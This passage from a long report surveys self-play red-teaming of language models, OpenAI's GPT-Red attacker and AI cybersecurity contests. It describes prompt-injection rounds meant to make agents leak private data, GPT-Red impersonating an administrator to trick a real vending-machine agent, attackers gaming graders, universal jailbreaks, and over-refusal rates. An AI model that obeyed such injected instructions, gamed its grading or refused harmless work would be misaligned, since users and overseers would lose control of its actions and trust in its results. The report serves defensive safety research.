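Liu and colleagues also trained models only as defenders, on fixed data, to test whether the self-play itself helped. The next table compares the two methods, both with the extra conversational training. The middle columns show how many of nine safety measures each method did better on, and the rest were ties. DAN is a collection of prompts that ask a model to play a character without rules.

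| Model | Self-play better | Defender-only better | WildJailbreak, defender-only / self-play | DAN, defender-only / self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 8 | 1 | 65.5% / 53.9% | 32.8% / 33.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 3 | 5 | 56.6% / 48.9% | 21.4% / 22.2% |
| Qwen 14B | 7 | 2 | 50.5% / 37.2% | 10.4% / 10.6% |
| Llama 8B | 2 | 6 | 25.9% / 21.4% | 23.0% / 23.9% |
| Llama 8B, refusals removed | 7 | 2 | 43.2% / 24.0% | 45.2% / 39.6% |

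The paper's main text gives this comparison for Qwen 14B, where self-play did well. The results across all five models are more mixed. All five did better with self-play on WildJailbreak, but that collection also supplied the requests the attacker learned to rewrite. On DAN, four of the five did no better with self-play.

Self-play works, but much of its advantage on unfamiliar attacks disappears when the models also get conversational training, which preserves their ability to converse. Without that training, self-play lowered the success rate of DAN attacks against Qwen 14B from 12.2% to 4.0%, and it beat defender-only training on DAN for four of the five models.

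AdvGame offers a cleaner test of whether the attacker needs to learn. Paulus and colleagues trained one defender against an attacker that improved and another against an attacker that had learned only the output format. On WildJailbreak, attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against the first defender and 16.6% against the second. The rates were 10.3% and 15.0% on DAN, and almost equal on HarmBench, at 4.7% and 5.1%.

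### Do the attacks stay varied?

A defender that keeps learning might prevent mode collapse in the attacker. Liu and colleagues found that self-play attacks were 17.8% more diverse in meaning than attacks from a model trained against a fixed defender. They also had GPT-4o sort the attacks into 35 tactics. The attacker trained against the fixed defender used a single tactic for 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic made up more than 30% of the self-play attacks.

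The link between varied attacks and a safer defender is less clear. Self-play without private reasoning produced the least varied attacks. Yet on three of the five models, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded less often against its defender than against the one trained with reasoning (both without the conversational training). This was partly because the defender trained without reasoning refused more requests of every kind.

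Longer experiments were also less encouraging. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained separate attackers and defenders with a system called AdvGRPO, and the attacker came to rely on a few ways of framing its requests. The researchers tried two published remedies that keep the attacker's choice of words more random. One helped slightly but was hard to tune, and the other left the dominant strategy unchanged.

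Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, reproduced the problem in three runs. After 24 updates, the attackers retained 61–63% of their original diversity, even though their success rates were still rising. Tava's follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), then compared a learning defender with a frozen one:

| Diversity retained | Learning defender | Frozen defender |
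|---|---|---|
| After 12 updates | 89.1% | 49.6% |
| After 24 updates | 55.2% | 51.9% |

A learning defender delayed the narrowing of the attacks but did not prevent it. If the experiment had stopped halfway, it would have looked like strong support for self-play. By the end, more than four fifths of the attacks against the learning defender began with the same four words.

There was only one run of each kind, and the learning defender may not have resisted the attacks much. Each of its updates was small, and by the end more than half of the training attacks still succeeded against it. By contrast, Self-RedTeam's defender learned to stop most attacks, which would push its attacker to look for new ones. Tava's result therefore doesn't refute Liu and colleagues', but it shows that diversity early in training doesn't reliably predict diversity later.

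Tava attributes the narrowing to the reward. Attacks similar to earlier successes were 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed than others, whether or not the defender had just changed, so an attacker rewarded only for success will increasingly repeat what it already does. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest adding a reward for new strategies or training against a pool of different defenders, as Wallace and colleagues did for GPT-Red.

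### What the training costs

The measured rate of over-refusal depends heavily on which harmless prompts are tested. Self-play without private reasoning reduced the Llama model's attack success rate on WildJailbreak to 2.4%. The model still answered 98.5% of the plain harmless questions in a test called XSTest, but it answered only 52.8% of the harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks, down from 98.4%. A developer who tested only the plain questions would have missed this drop.

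Other safety training can make a model refuse more harmless questions. Liu and colleagues tested a published Llama model trained with LLM-LAT. It was safer than their own model on most measures, but it answered only one of XSTest's 250 harmless questions (0.4%). The original Llama model had answered 92.4%.

Self-play alone also made models worse in conversation. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of a stronger model. Qwen 14B's score fell from 36.9% to 21.0% after self-play, and to 22.5% after defender-only training. Most of the loss seems to come from making the defender reason in a fixed format, though Liu and colleagues blame training purely for the game's reward. In their experiments, self-play without private reasoning left the score at 37.7%. Wen and colleagues also found that the fixed format reduced their defender's general ability, and they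 now require it only of the attacker.

The extra conversational training restored Qwen 14B's score to 38.1%, but the attack success rate rose from 27.2% to 37.2% on WildJailbreak and from 4.0% to 10.6% on DAN. Even with this training, scores fell on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions about things like length and format. Qwen 14B dropped from 80.4% to 74.3% and the ordinary Llama model from 77.3% to 69.3%. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, hardly changed.

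Paulus and colleagues found larger losses when they trained the Llama model themselves with Self-RedTeam's public code. Its score on Arena-Hard, another test of conversational quality, dropped from 33.6% to 13.6%. It answered 72.8% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, compared with the 93.6% that Liu and colleagues report. Different training recipes may explain the gap, since the conversational training is optional.

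Training can also weaken a model's existing defenses, much as a software update can cause a regression. The original Llama model responded safely to 92.0% of XSTest's plainly harmful requests. The share was 86.3% after self-play and 83.8% after defender-only training, even though both trained models had become much better at resisting disguised requests. The conversational training raised the self-play model's share to 94.3%, above the original model's.

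*Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (2025) stopped after two rounds of attack and defense and warns that more could cause catastrophic forgetting, where a model loses old skills as it learns new ones. As a precaution, the paper restarted from the original model each time and trained it on the attacks from every round so far. Old attacks therefore stay in the training data, as in fictitious self-play.

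### One model or two, and how to judge

Several related systems differ from Self-RedTeam in whether the two sides share weights and in how a judge scores them:

| System | Weights | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | Shared | A classifier labels each prompt and answer |
| AdvGame | Separate | A language model picks the better of two answers |
| WaltzRL | Separate | A language model labels each answer as unsafe, over-refusing or neither |
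| MAGIC | Separate | A classifier labels each answer |
| AdvGRPO | Separate | GPT-4.1 scores each answer from 0 to 1 |

Paulus and colleagues argue against sharing weights between attacker and defender, saying that a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted is already unsafe as a defender. They add that training one model for opposite goals may confuse both roles, and that the attacker may learn to refuse to attack. Wen and colleagues make a similar objection. But one model needs less memory than two, and Self-RedTeam's results show that a single model can learn both roles. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) also uses one model for both roles and adds replay of past experience.

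No experiment changes only the weight sharing, but a variant called AdvGame-GRPO comes close. Its judge scores one answer at a time, as Self-RedTeam's does, but it has separate weights and a different reward scheme.

| Attack success on Qwen 7B | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% |
| AdvGame-GRPO | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |

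On HarmBench and DAN, most of the improvement came with the last step, which introduced pairwise judging and a training method built around it. Separate weights can account for at most the smaller improvement at the first step.

In another experiment, Paulus and colleagues kept AdvGame's training method but had the judge score answers one at a time instead of comparing them. The HarmBench rate rose from 4.7% to 14.1%, and the WildJailbreak rate from 8.5% to 30.8%. During training, this version had seemed to do better because its own judge gave both players higher scores. They think the players had learned to exploit the judge, and that comparisons are harder to exploit than scores.

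AdvGame also rejects the zero-sum game. If the attacker earns whatever the defender loses, it can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good way to deflect a harmful request. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker when the defender answers a harmful request helpfully or deflects a harmless one. This makes the attacker more useful, but the theorem no longer applies as stated.

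*The Alignment Waltz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents WaltzRL, a method developed at Meta that replaces the contest with cooperation. One model answers the user, and another reviews the answer and suggests changes if it is unsafe or needlessly cautious. The reviewer's main reward is the answer's score after the revision minus its score before. The reviewer earns a point for turning a needless refusal into a helpful answer and loses one for spoiling a good answer. Unsafe answers to WildJailbreak attacks fell from 39.0% to 4.6%, and refusals of harmless prompts in another test, OR-Bench, fell from 45.3% to 9.9%. Few other methods improved both at once. However, the developer has to run both models for users. No attacker learns during training, so the results also give little evidence of how WaltzRL would perform against an attacker that adapts.

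MAGIC and AdvGRPO also train an attacker and a defender against each other, but they prepare the attacker first. In MAGIC, Wen and colleagues taught the attacker 20 known ways to rewrite a request, because an ordinary model often refuses to write attacks. In AdvGRPO, Bullwinkel and colleagues trained the attacker alone before adding the defender. They found that the defender otherwise dominates, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. Replacing a 7-billion-parameter attacker with a 14-billion-parameter one also made the defender more robust, reducing the WildJailbreak success rate from 31.7% to 21.2%, but the share of harmless prompts the defender answered fell from 95.6% to 88.8%.

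The defenders trained by Bullwinkel and colleagues, AdvGame and Self-RedTeam all answer about as many harmless XSTest questions as the untrained Qwen model. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that their own defenders answer 95.6%, compared with 81.2% for AdvGame's and 82.8% for Self-RedTeam's, but the gap comes from how two groups scored answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues also measured 95.6% for the untrained model, while the AdvGame and Self-RedTeam figures come from Paulus and colleagues, who measured 82.4% for it.

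*TriPlay-RL* (2026) aims to train the judge as well as the attacker and defender. The judge might learn to recognize harm it had missed. But if it grows more lenient, both players' rewards will shift too, and only a judge kept out of training could reveal the change.

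## Self-play at production scale: GPT-Red

Self-RedTeam's largest model had 14 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards. With GPT-Red, OpenAI applied self-play at the scale of its production models. Wallace and colleagues started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and trained it to attack other models. They used about as much compute as OpenAI had spent on reinforcement learning for its recent GPT-5 models, and they call this the largest published safety training run. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red in-house but used its attacks to train GPT-5.6, a family of three models released in July 2026: Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna.

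GPT-Red trains mostly on prompt injection, where success is often easy to verify. A script can check whether the defender sent a file to the wrong address, much as a sanitizer detects whether a program read forbidden memory. Jailbreaks make up a smaller part of the training, and scoring them still requires judging what the defender's answer means. A rubric measures how close that answer comes to the most harmful one possible.

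### One round of training

Most of the exercises began as ordinary tasks that OpenAI already used to teach its models to browse, handle email or write code. Wallace and colleagues turned them into attack exercises by giving the attacker control over a small part of what the defender reads. If the bookshop's assistant had to summarize customer reviews, for example, the attacker might be allowed to rewrite one review. A round then goes like this:

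1. The training program picks a task and a defender.
2. It picks the place where the attacker may write, usually a single web page, email or other tool result, and sets a goal, such as getting the defender to send out private data.
3. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, studies the response and revises. It then submits one final attack, and the program discards the trial runs.
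4. Programs and language models check that the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns nothing.
5. The program inserts the attack, and the defender carries on with its task from that point.
6. The attacker earns a reward if it reached its goal. The defender earns one if it ignored the attack and finished its original task.
7. Both models learn from the result.

The validity check keeps the attacker realistic. Without it, the attacker could win by editing files that no outsider could change, such as the user's standing instructions to the model. For jailbreaks, the check also rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden content and only ask for a translation, since the attacker would learn nothing new from the answer.

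The program scores the two sides separately, so both can lose. If the defender ignores the attack but fails the task, neither side earns anything. The game is therefore not zero-sum, so Liu and colleagues' equilibrium theorem doesn't directly apply.

The trial runs in step 3 make the attacker much stronger. In a test with an attacker that did not learn, revising one attack based on the defender's responses worked better than making the same number of unrelated attempts, and the advantage grew with more attempts. GPT-Red is sometimes also given the probabilities the defender assigned to its words. Few outsiders have that much access, but a developer wants to find weaknesses before outsiders do.

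### Keeping the attacks varied

GPT-Red's developers found, as in the smaller experiments, that attackers tended to narrow to a few kinds of attack. When they trained only the attacker, this narrowing was more likely, and the attacker did well mainly against the defender it had practiced on. When they trained one defender alongside it, the attacker often still settled on a narrow class of attacks. These findings fit Tava's results, though Wallace and colleagues give no figures for them.

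Their solution was to train the attacker against many defenders with different strengths. If no single attack beats them all, the attacker has to probe each one for its weakness. To see whether this worked, the researchers trained an early attacker against nine frozen defenders, then took the attacks that had beaten one defender and replayed them against the other eight. The attacks often failed, which suggests the attacker had tailored them to specific defenders.

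Some of those failures could be due to chance, since a model's answers vary. A tailored attack that works only on one old model may do little to improve a new one, so the most useful attacks for training GPT-5.6 were those that exploited weaknesses it shared with its predecessors.

Wallace and colleagues also checked whether the attacker and defender were cycling through the same strategies, as players can in rock-paper-scissors. They saved versions of both throughout a smaller run and played them against one another. Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones against every version of the defender. If the attacker had been forgetting old methods as it learned new ones, it should have done worse against some of the early defenders. This is good evidence of progress, though it comes from a single type of task.

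Another small experiment tested whether the attacker needs to learn. The researchers trained a smaller GPT-5 model against each of three attackers: a fixed model, a fixed model that could try out its attacks first, and a model that learned through self-play. The defender trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and became the most robust to direct prompt injections it had not trained on.

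The attackers also learned to exploit the grading. In one exercise, the defender's instructions banned emojis, symbols and pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the grading program counted the Chinese characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues describe exploiting such ambiguous cases as a common trick. Training on this case could needlessly teach a defender to avoid Chinese. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the model, describes a later version of these tests with clearer grading that is harder to exploit.

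### How good an attacker is it?

GPT-Red's best-known result comes from a replica of a public prompt-injection contest held in late 2025. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for people. People outdid the search program in Nasr and colleagues' contest, but there a scenario counted if any one participant succeeded, whereas the 13% appears to be an average over human attacks. If one success per scenario had been enough, people would presumably have scored higher than 13%.

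Part of GPT-Red's lead also comes from practicing on the target. Without that access, an ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people, and with it, considerably better. GPT-Red did better still, so its training helped too. Wallace and colleagues caution that the result doesn't mean GPT-Red is better than people in general, because people may find scenarios or whole classes of attack that it misses.

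GPT-Red can also attack systems it wasn't trained on. OpenAI's office has a vending machine run by an AI agent, which sets prices and takes orders over a chat service. After practicing in a simulation, GPT-Red posed as a trusted administrator and got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. In a separate test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each tried to extract data from a coding agent in ten unfamiliar scenarios. They did about equally well on the easy ones, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding new attacks.

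### Testing GPT-5.6

OpenAI trained GPT-Red through self-play, then used the finished model to generate attacks for GPT-5.6's training. GPT-5.6, the production model, did not take part in the self-play. It learned from GPT-Red's attacks, as in ordinary adversarial training. The small experiment with three attackers is direct evidence that self-play helps a defender. GPT-5.6's results are evidence that training on a strong attacker's attacks helps, but they also reflect everything else that changed between models.

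Wallace and colleagues kept several kinds of material out of the training so that they could test for overfitting:

| Kept out of training | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| The more successful half of GPT-Red's attacks, one dataset from each kind of task, and all agentic coding tasks | Resisted more than 50% of attacks on every set, and 89% on the best |
| A repeat of the 2025 contest, with GPT-Red as the attacker | Fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded |
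| The attacks that people wrote for the 2025 contest | Resisted all of them, after a manual check corrected one grading error |

Training on the weaker half of the attacks and testing on the stronger half is harder than a random split, which would have put equally strong attacks in both halves. But a stronger attack may just be a better-worded version of one that GPT-5.6 had seen. Leaving out all the coding tasks is a better test of whether the model can cope with new situations, though it still faced the same attacker. On the sets with the lowest scores, close to half of the strongest attacks still worked. Grading errors may account for part of this, since Wallace and colleagues say that mislabeled cases sometimes made a perfect score impossible.

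The result of under 4% has a different weakness. GPT-Red had never trained against GPT-5.6, which had already trained on GPT-Red's attacks. The test was still much harder than replaying a fixed list of attacks, because GPT-Red could adapt by trying out drafts. OpenAI also ran it without the additional safeguards that protect its products. A tougher test would first let GPT-Red train against GPT-5.6, or use an attacker built by someone else.

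The largest improvement was against attacks that imitate the defender's reasoning, so that the defender mistakes an outsider's instructions for its own plan. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. GPT-5.1 had no training against a strong automated attacker, but it is also several versions older, so other improvements may have contributed. An early version of GPT-Red had already discovered this class of attack, so OpenAI could train against it. The result is like a patch that stops a reported exploit and most of its variants. It doesn't show how GPT-5.6 would do against a class that GPT-Red had missed. However, other researchers discovered the same class independently, so GPT-Red does find weaknesses that outsiders would also find.

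### Other people's attacks

GPT-5.6 does much worse on the security company Gray Swan's benchmark of indirect prompt injections. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes these results from Anthropic's report on its own model, Claude Opus 5. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) gives OpenAI's success rates for GPT-Red's indirect attacks, calculated as the number of successes divided by the number of times the attacker queried the defender.

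| Model | GPT-Red's attacks, success per query | Gray Swan's benchmark, success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

The two tests rank the models in opposite orders. The differences in the first column are small and may be noise, in which case GPT-Red failed to distinguish between models that differ by a factor of two on outside attacks. Alternatively, the cheaper models may be too weak to follow GPT-Red's more elaborate instructions, which would make them look safer than they are. Either way, a developer who used only GPT-Red would not have learned that Luna was the most vulnerable of the three.

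For Sol, most of the gap between the two columns comes from the number of attempts. A single attempt on Gray Swan's benchmark succeeded 3.1% of the time, close to OpenAI's own figure. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would be 38%. The actual figure was 20.0%, which suggests that Sol is much weaker in some scenarios than in others.

The benchmark also shows almost no progress from GPT-5.5 (20.8%) to Sol (20.0%), even though only Sol had trained on attacks from the finished GPT-Red. This suggests that OpenAI's latest gains against its own attacker carried over poorly to other people's attacks. It doesn't mean that the whole approach failed, because GPT-5.5 had trained on attacks from an earlier version of GPT-Red. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and chose to publish the comparison, but OpenAI later reported an even worse result for Sol.

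That report, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), covers a successor released in September, for which OpenAI scaled up the GPT-Red method further. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 27.0% of the time against Sol and 8.5% against Astra. Sol's figure probably differs from the earlier 20.0% because the two reports used different attacks, so scores shouldn't be compared across reports.

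Astra's failure rate against GPT-Red's indirect attacks was 0.21%, compared with 3.77% for Sol, an 18-fold improvement. On Gray Swan's attacks, the improvement was only about threefold. Different counting rules explain little of this gap, because if the 15 attempts are treated as independent, Gray Swan's figures correspond to about 2.1% per attempt for Sol and 0.6% for Astra, a 3.5-fold improvement. Astra therefore improved much more against the attacker OpenAI trains with than against outside attacks, which is what overfitting would produce. The threefold improvement on outside attacks is still valuable, though some of it may come from Astra's additional safeguards, which OpenAI left on for this test.

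### Jailbreaks

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks, multi-turn conversations and image-based attacks. The results for GPT-5.6 are consistent with this. OpenAI found that Sol resisted multi-turn jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5 did, without the improvement seen for direct prompt injection.

Single-prompt tests can miss this weakness. VentureBeat reports that when the security company Promptfoo tested GPT-5.2, an earlier model, jailbreaks succeeded 4.3% of the time at baseline and 78.5% over several turns.

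OpenAI also ran a separate automated search for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different forbidden requests without being redesigned. The search took more than 700,000 GPU hours. OpenAI tested the best jailbreak it found on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. At first, an attacker using it could complete 10.0% of the tasks without being blocked. After OpenAI changed its safeguards, that fell to 0%.

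That figure applies to one jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute found other universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests in every round of its tests, often within hours. Its testers had unusual access, including to the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, so an ordinary attacker would probably need longer. OpenAI worked to block each jailbreak the institute reported, but the institute expects further testing to uncover similar ones.

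OpenAI improved its tests for Astra. Half the prompts in the fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacker that had supplied no training data, and the attackers in the multi-turn tests were also new to the model and quite different from those used in training. Astra did better than earlier models on the multi-turn tests, which is stronger evidence of robustness than a good score against GPT-Red. OpenAI also replays jailbreaks from earlier rounds as regression tests, to make sure they haven't started working again.

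### Did the models become too cautious?

A model that has learned to distrust instructions in emails might also ignore instructions that its user wants it to follow. If the bookshop's owner asked an overtrained assistant to open a supplier's email and fill in the attached form, it might treat the request as an attack. Wallace and colleagues report that they tested for over-refusal and found normal capabilities unaffected, but publish no figures.

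OpenAI reports that Sol answered 98.9% of harmless requests about advanced biology, up from 91.7% for GPT-5.5. It responded safely to 94.3% of the most dangerous requests, down from 95.8%. The training against GPT-Red evidently didn't make Sol refuse more in this area. But these tests used questions from users, so they don't show whether Sol ignores legitimate instructions in emails or files.

Refusals can also come from the safeguards around a model. OpenAI made Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and accepted that this would hinder some legitimate users. Those users can retry a blocked request on a less capable model. Testing Sol without its safeguards would miss these refusals, so a fair measure of over-refusal has to cover the whole product.

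### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's models do better than OpenAI's in the Gray Swan results Schneier quotes. Attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8, 2.6% against Claude Mythos 5 and 2.0% against Opus 5. An attacker was less likely to succeed against Opus 5 in 15 attempts than against Sol in one. These scores can't show whether Anthropic's training methods are better than self-play, because the models differ in many other ways.

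Anthropic also tests the browser version of Claude with an automated attacker. It makes 100 attempts in each test environment, trying and combining techniques that are already known to work. This makes it a demanding test of known attacks, but it is less likely to find new ones than an attacker trained to discover them.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of what attackers try, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3% (at 95% confidence). But attackers don't choose at random and will look for scenarios the test left out.

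Less is public about Google's models. Wallace and colleagues cite *Lessons from defending Gemini against indirect prompt injections* (2025) among earlier work that either prompted a model to attack or trained an attacker on narrow goals in a few environments. For Gemini 3, VentureBeat found that Google had published only relative improvements in resistance to prompt injection. These can't be compared with other companies' results, because a drop in attack success from 40% to 20% and a drop from 2% to 1% are both 50% reductions.

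## What people still had to do

DARPA kept people away from the machines in both finals, even when Mayhem failed in 2016. In 2025, the teams lost access to their systems when the scored round opened. But people had spent months choosing targets, writing rules and building the arena. Afterward, people checked the results and reported the software's flaws to its owners.

In AIxCC, people did part of the technical work during preparation by supplying harnesses and build instructions for every scored challenge. The organizers also set five challenges without harnesses but did not score them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future contest could have the systems write their own harnesses and handle unfamiliar build tools, which would be a much harder test.

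### Rules and containment

The 2016 organizers expected far too many submissions for experts to score by hand, so they relied entirely on a formula. Price and colleagues attacked their own formula in advance, focusing much of this work on collusion, such as the use of sham entrants. Because of what they found, a patch in the qualifier scored nothing unless it stopped at least one of the author's exploits, and replacing a service in the final took it offline for a round. The organizers also limited each machine to ten attacks per round on each rival service.

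Containing the machines was easier. They competed in a sealed environment. The programs they attacked were written for the contest and ran only on its miniature operating system, so an exploit that escaped would have had nothing to attack.

AIxCC could not isolate its entrants as completely, because they worked on real software and relied on commercial language models. DARPA let each system connect only to the contest's own servers, approved language-model services, and whatever a challenge needed to build and run. A team that used a custom model had to get approval at least seven days before a round and give the organizers everything they needed to reproduce the model.

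DARPA also banned strategies that would be hard to exclude with a formula. Teams risked disqualification for:

- unrealistic patches, such as stopping a program from freeing the same memory twice by deleting every instruction that frees memory
- patches that hid a flaw from the sanitizer
- models that worked as lookup tables of vulnerabilities in likely projects
- comparing the challenge code with the team's own copy of the original project, which could have exposed the planted flaws at once

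DARPA acknowledged that the scoring might contain loopholes and banned teams from exploiting them. Several entrants had benefited from tricks that the formula allowed in 2016, but in 2025 the organizers could disqualify a team for using one. Someone had to judge whether a strategy violated the spirit of the competition. DARPA planned audits after each round, which could include human review, and encouraged teams to ask in advance if they were unsure about a strategy.

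The organizers also rehearsed, running several internal rounds between January and March 2025. They then held three compulsory but unscored rounds for the teams, which opened on April 1, May 6 and June 5. The scored round opened on June 26. As in the final, nobody could touch a system during a rehearsal, and teams got their data back afterward. Zhang and colleagues report that organizers and teams both found problems this way and made changes that prevented failures in the final. The day after the third rehearsal opened, DARPA also issued a new version of its guide, under which duplicate proofs no longer counted against a team's accuracy.

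Even after three rehearsals, the second- and third-placed systems stopped working partway through the final. If full disks were the cause, a person with access could probably have had them running again within the hour. The contest had to keep people out to test what the systems could do alone, but anyone using one at work would restart it. The final scores therefore probably understate what these systems could do with a little supervision.

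People also caused some of the machines' failures. In 2016, one machine kept broken replacements running despite the game's failure reports. Its builders told Price and colleagues that at the last minute they had removed the code for responding to such reports.

### Checking the repairs

The most laborious job after AIxCC was reading patches. Zhang and colleagues' two reviewers spent two person-weeks on the patches from the laboratory test of two coding agents. If a person-week is 40 hours and they read only the 110 patches that had passed every automatic check, they spent about 44 minutes on each. At that pace, one person would need more than eleven weeks to read the 630 patches in Team Atlanta's 2026 follow-up.

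Writing the patches cost $341 in language-model fees. If the reviewers had earned $50 an hour, the review would have cost about $4,000, nearly twelve times as much. Cheaper models would barely reduce the total, because most of the expense comes from checking which patches are right.

GPT-Red's tests and Amazon's contest also needed people as judges. In both, an automatic check did most of the sorting, and people decided the cases it could not settle or had got wrong.

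People can also help a machine during the search. *Rise of the HaCRS* (Shoshitaishvili, Weissbacher and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that directs the work and assigns people small, well-defined tasks. It builds on Shellphish's Mechanical Phish, whose weakness was that it could not infer what a program was for. Someone with no security training can often work out how to play a simple game, for instance, and so produce input that random changes would almost never generate. The fuzzer can then start from that input. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues found that help from non-experts significantly improved the machine's results.

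By the time of AIxCC, language models had taken over much of this job, so a task that needs people in one contest may not need them in the next. Models may also take over patch review, but success there is harder to check because a bad patch can pass every available test. In 2016, a program's response to an input showed immediately whether a helper had succeeded.

### From a finding to a fix

A flaw in real software is not fixed until the project's maintainers, the people who look after it, accept a repair. According to Zhang and colleagues, AIxCC's systems found 25 unplanted flaws in ten projects and wrote patches for 12 of them. The contractor Kudu Dynamics worked with OSTIF, a nonprofit that organizes security reviews of open-source software, and the security firm ADALogics to coordinate the reports to maintainers. *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*, published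 by ARPA-H, the US health research agency that co-sponsored the contest, mentions one flaw that maintainers had found and patched in parallel. Because there were only 25 flaws, the three organizations could handle each report individually.

Anthropic has had to deal with thousands. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations access to its Mythos models to find flaws in important software. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself and records part of what it finds in a public ledger. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives the counts for November 2, as analyzed by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck:

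| Status in the ledger | Entries |
|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Total | 7,349 |

Only about 4% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported were marked as fixed, and the trend looks even worse. Garrity calculates in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that Anthropic had added almost 12,000 findings to its total since early September but only 15 fixes.

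The true number of fixes is probably higher. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), published on November 30, lists 629 confirmed patches among 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 projects. The 5,087 matches the number marked as disclosed on November 2, so the increase may come from counting fixes differently among the same reports rather than from 412 repairs in four weeks. Garrity, using other public records, had found 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, which also suggests that the ledger is out of date. But even with 629 fixes, about seven in eight reported flaws had no confirmed patch.

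The ledger also covers only part of the project. Companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can find and patch flaws in their own software without those flaws appearing in the ledger, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out. Emberson's *Disclosed CVEs* (2026) counted about 1,300 serious vulnerabilities that notable organizations disclosed in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Mythos. A company usually publishes a flaw in its own product together with a fix, so large companies with paid security staff may be keeping up much better than the open-source projects in the ledger.

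The delay begins before a report reaches a maintainer. Anthropic says in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that the number of people available limits its ability to validate findings. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026), reviewers had examined 5,008 candidates by August 26 and 6,376 by November 2. They reviewed 1,368 in those ten weeks, while the models added nearly nine times as many. At that pace, reviewing the remaining 31,590 would take more than four years, even if the models found nothing else.

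Maintainers can skip the wait for human review by signing up for Anthropic's scanning service, which sends them the model's reports directly. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page recommends the service only to projects that can already keep up with verified reports, and acknowledges that many projects are overwhelmed. Poireault notes that Anthropic had also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked for everything in bulk.

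Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. By early November, the project had published 34 of them. Of those, it had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and left nine undecided. About three quarters of the 25 decided reports were therefore wrong about the security risk, though some may still have described ordinary bugs.

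Garrity thinks this casts doubt on Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of its findings are real. The two figures probably measure different things. The 94.2% is the share of candidates that outside reviewers confirmed (6,009 of 6,376), while VulnCheck treats the curl reports as output of the scanning service, which sends them out unreviewed. The 1,654 duplicates don't contradict the 94.2% either, since a duplicate can be a real flaw that somebody reported earlier. Curl is only one project, and its maintainers may define a vulnerability more strictly than Anthropic's reviewers do. Still, the maintainers had to check the reports, which is the same kind of work that Anthropic no longer had enough people to do.

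Anthropic is also giving maintainers less time to fix flaws. From January 1, 2027, it will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them and others after 45, instead of the current 90 days for both. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives two reasons: models can help write fixes, and when one model finds a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. The company will negotiate longer deadlines for software that is hard to update, and the new deadlines won't apply to reports that nobody has reviewed. Serious flaws already past the 90-day limit get one more month.

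If an attacker's model can find the same flaw next month, keeping it quiet for three months mostly benefits the attacker. But a shorter disclosure deadline helps only if the maintainer has time to fix the flaw. Anthropic acknowledges the added pressure and says it will send a patch or workaround where possible, and agree on a pace before sending many reports to one project. Someone still has to check those patches, and reviewers in the laboratory experiment rejected about four in ten patches.

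### The case for automating more

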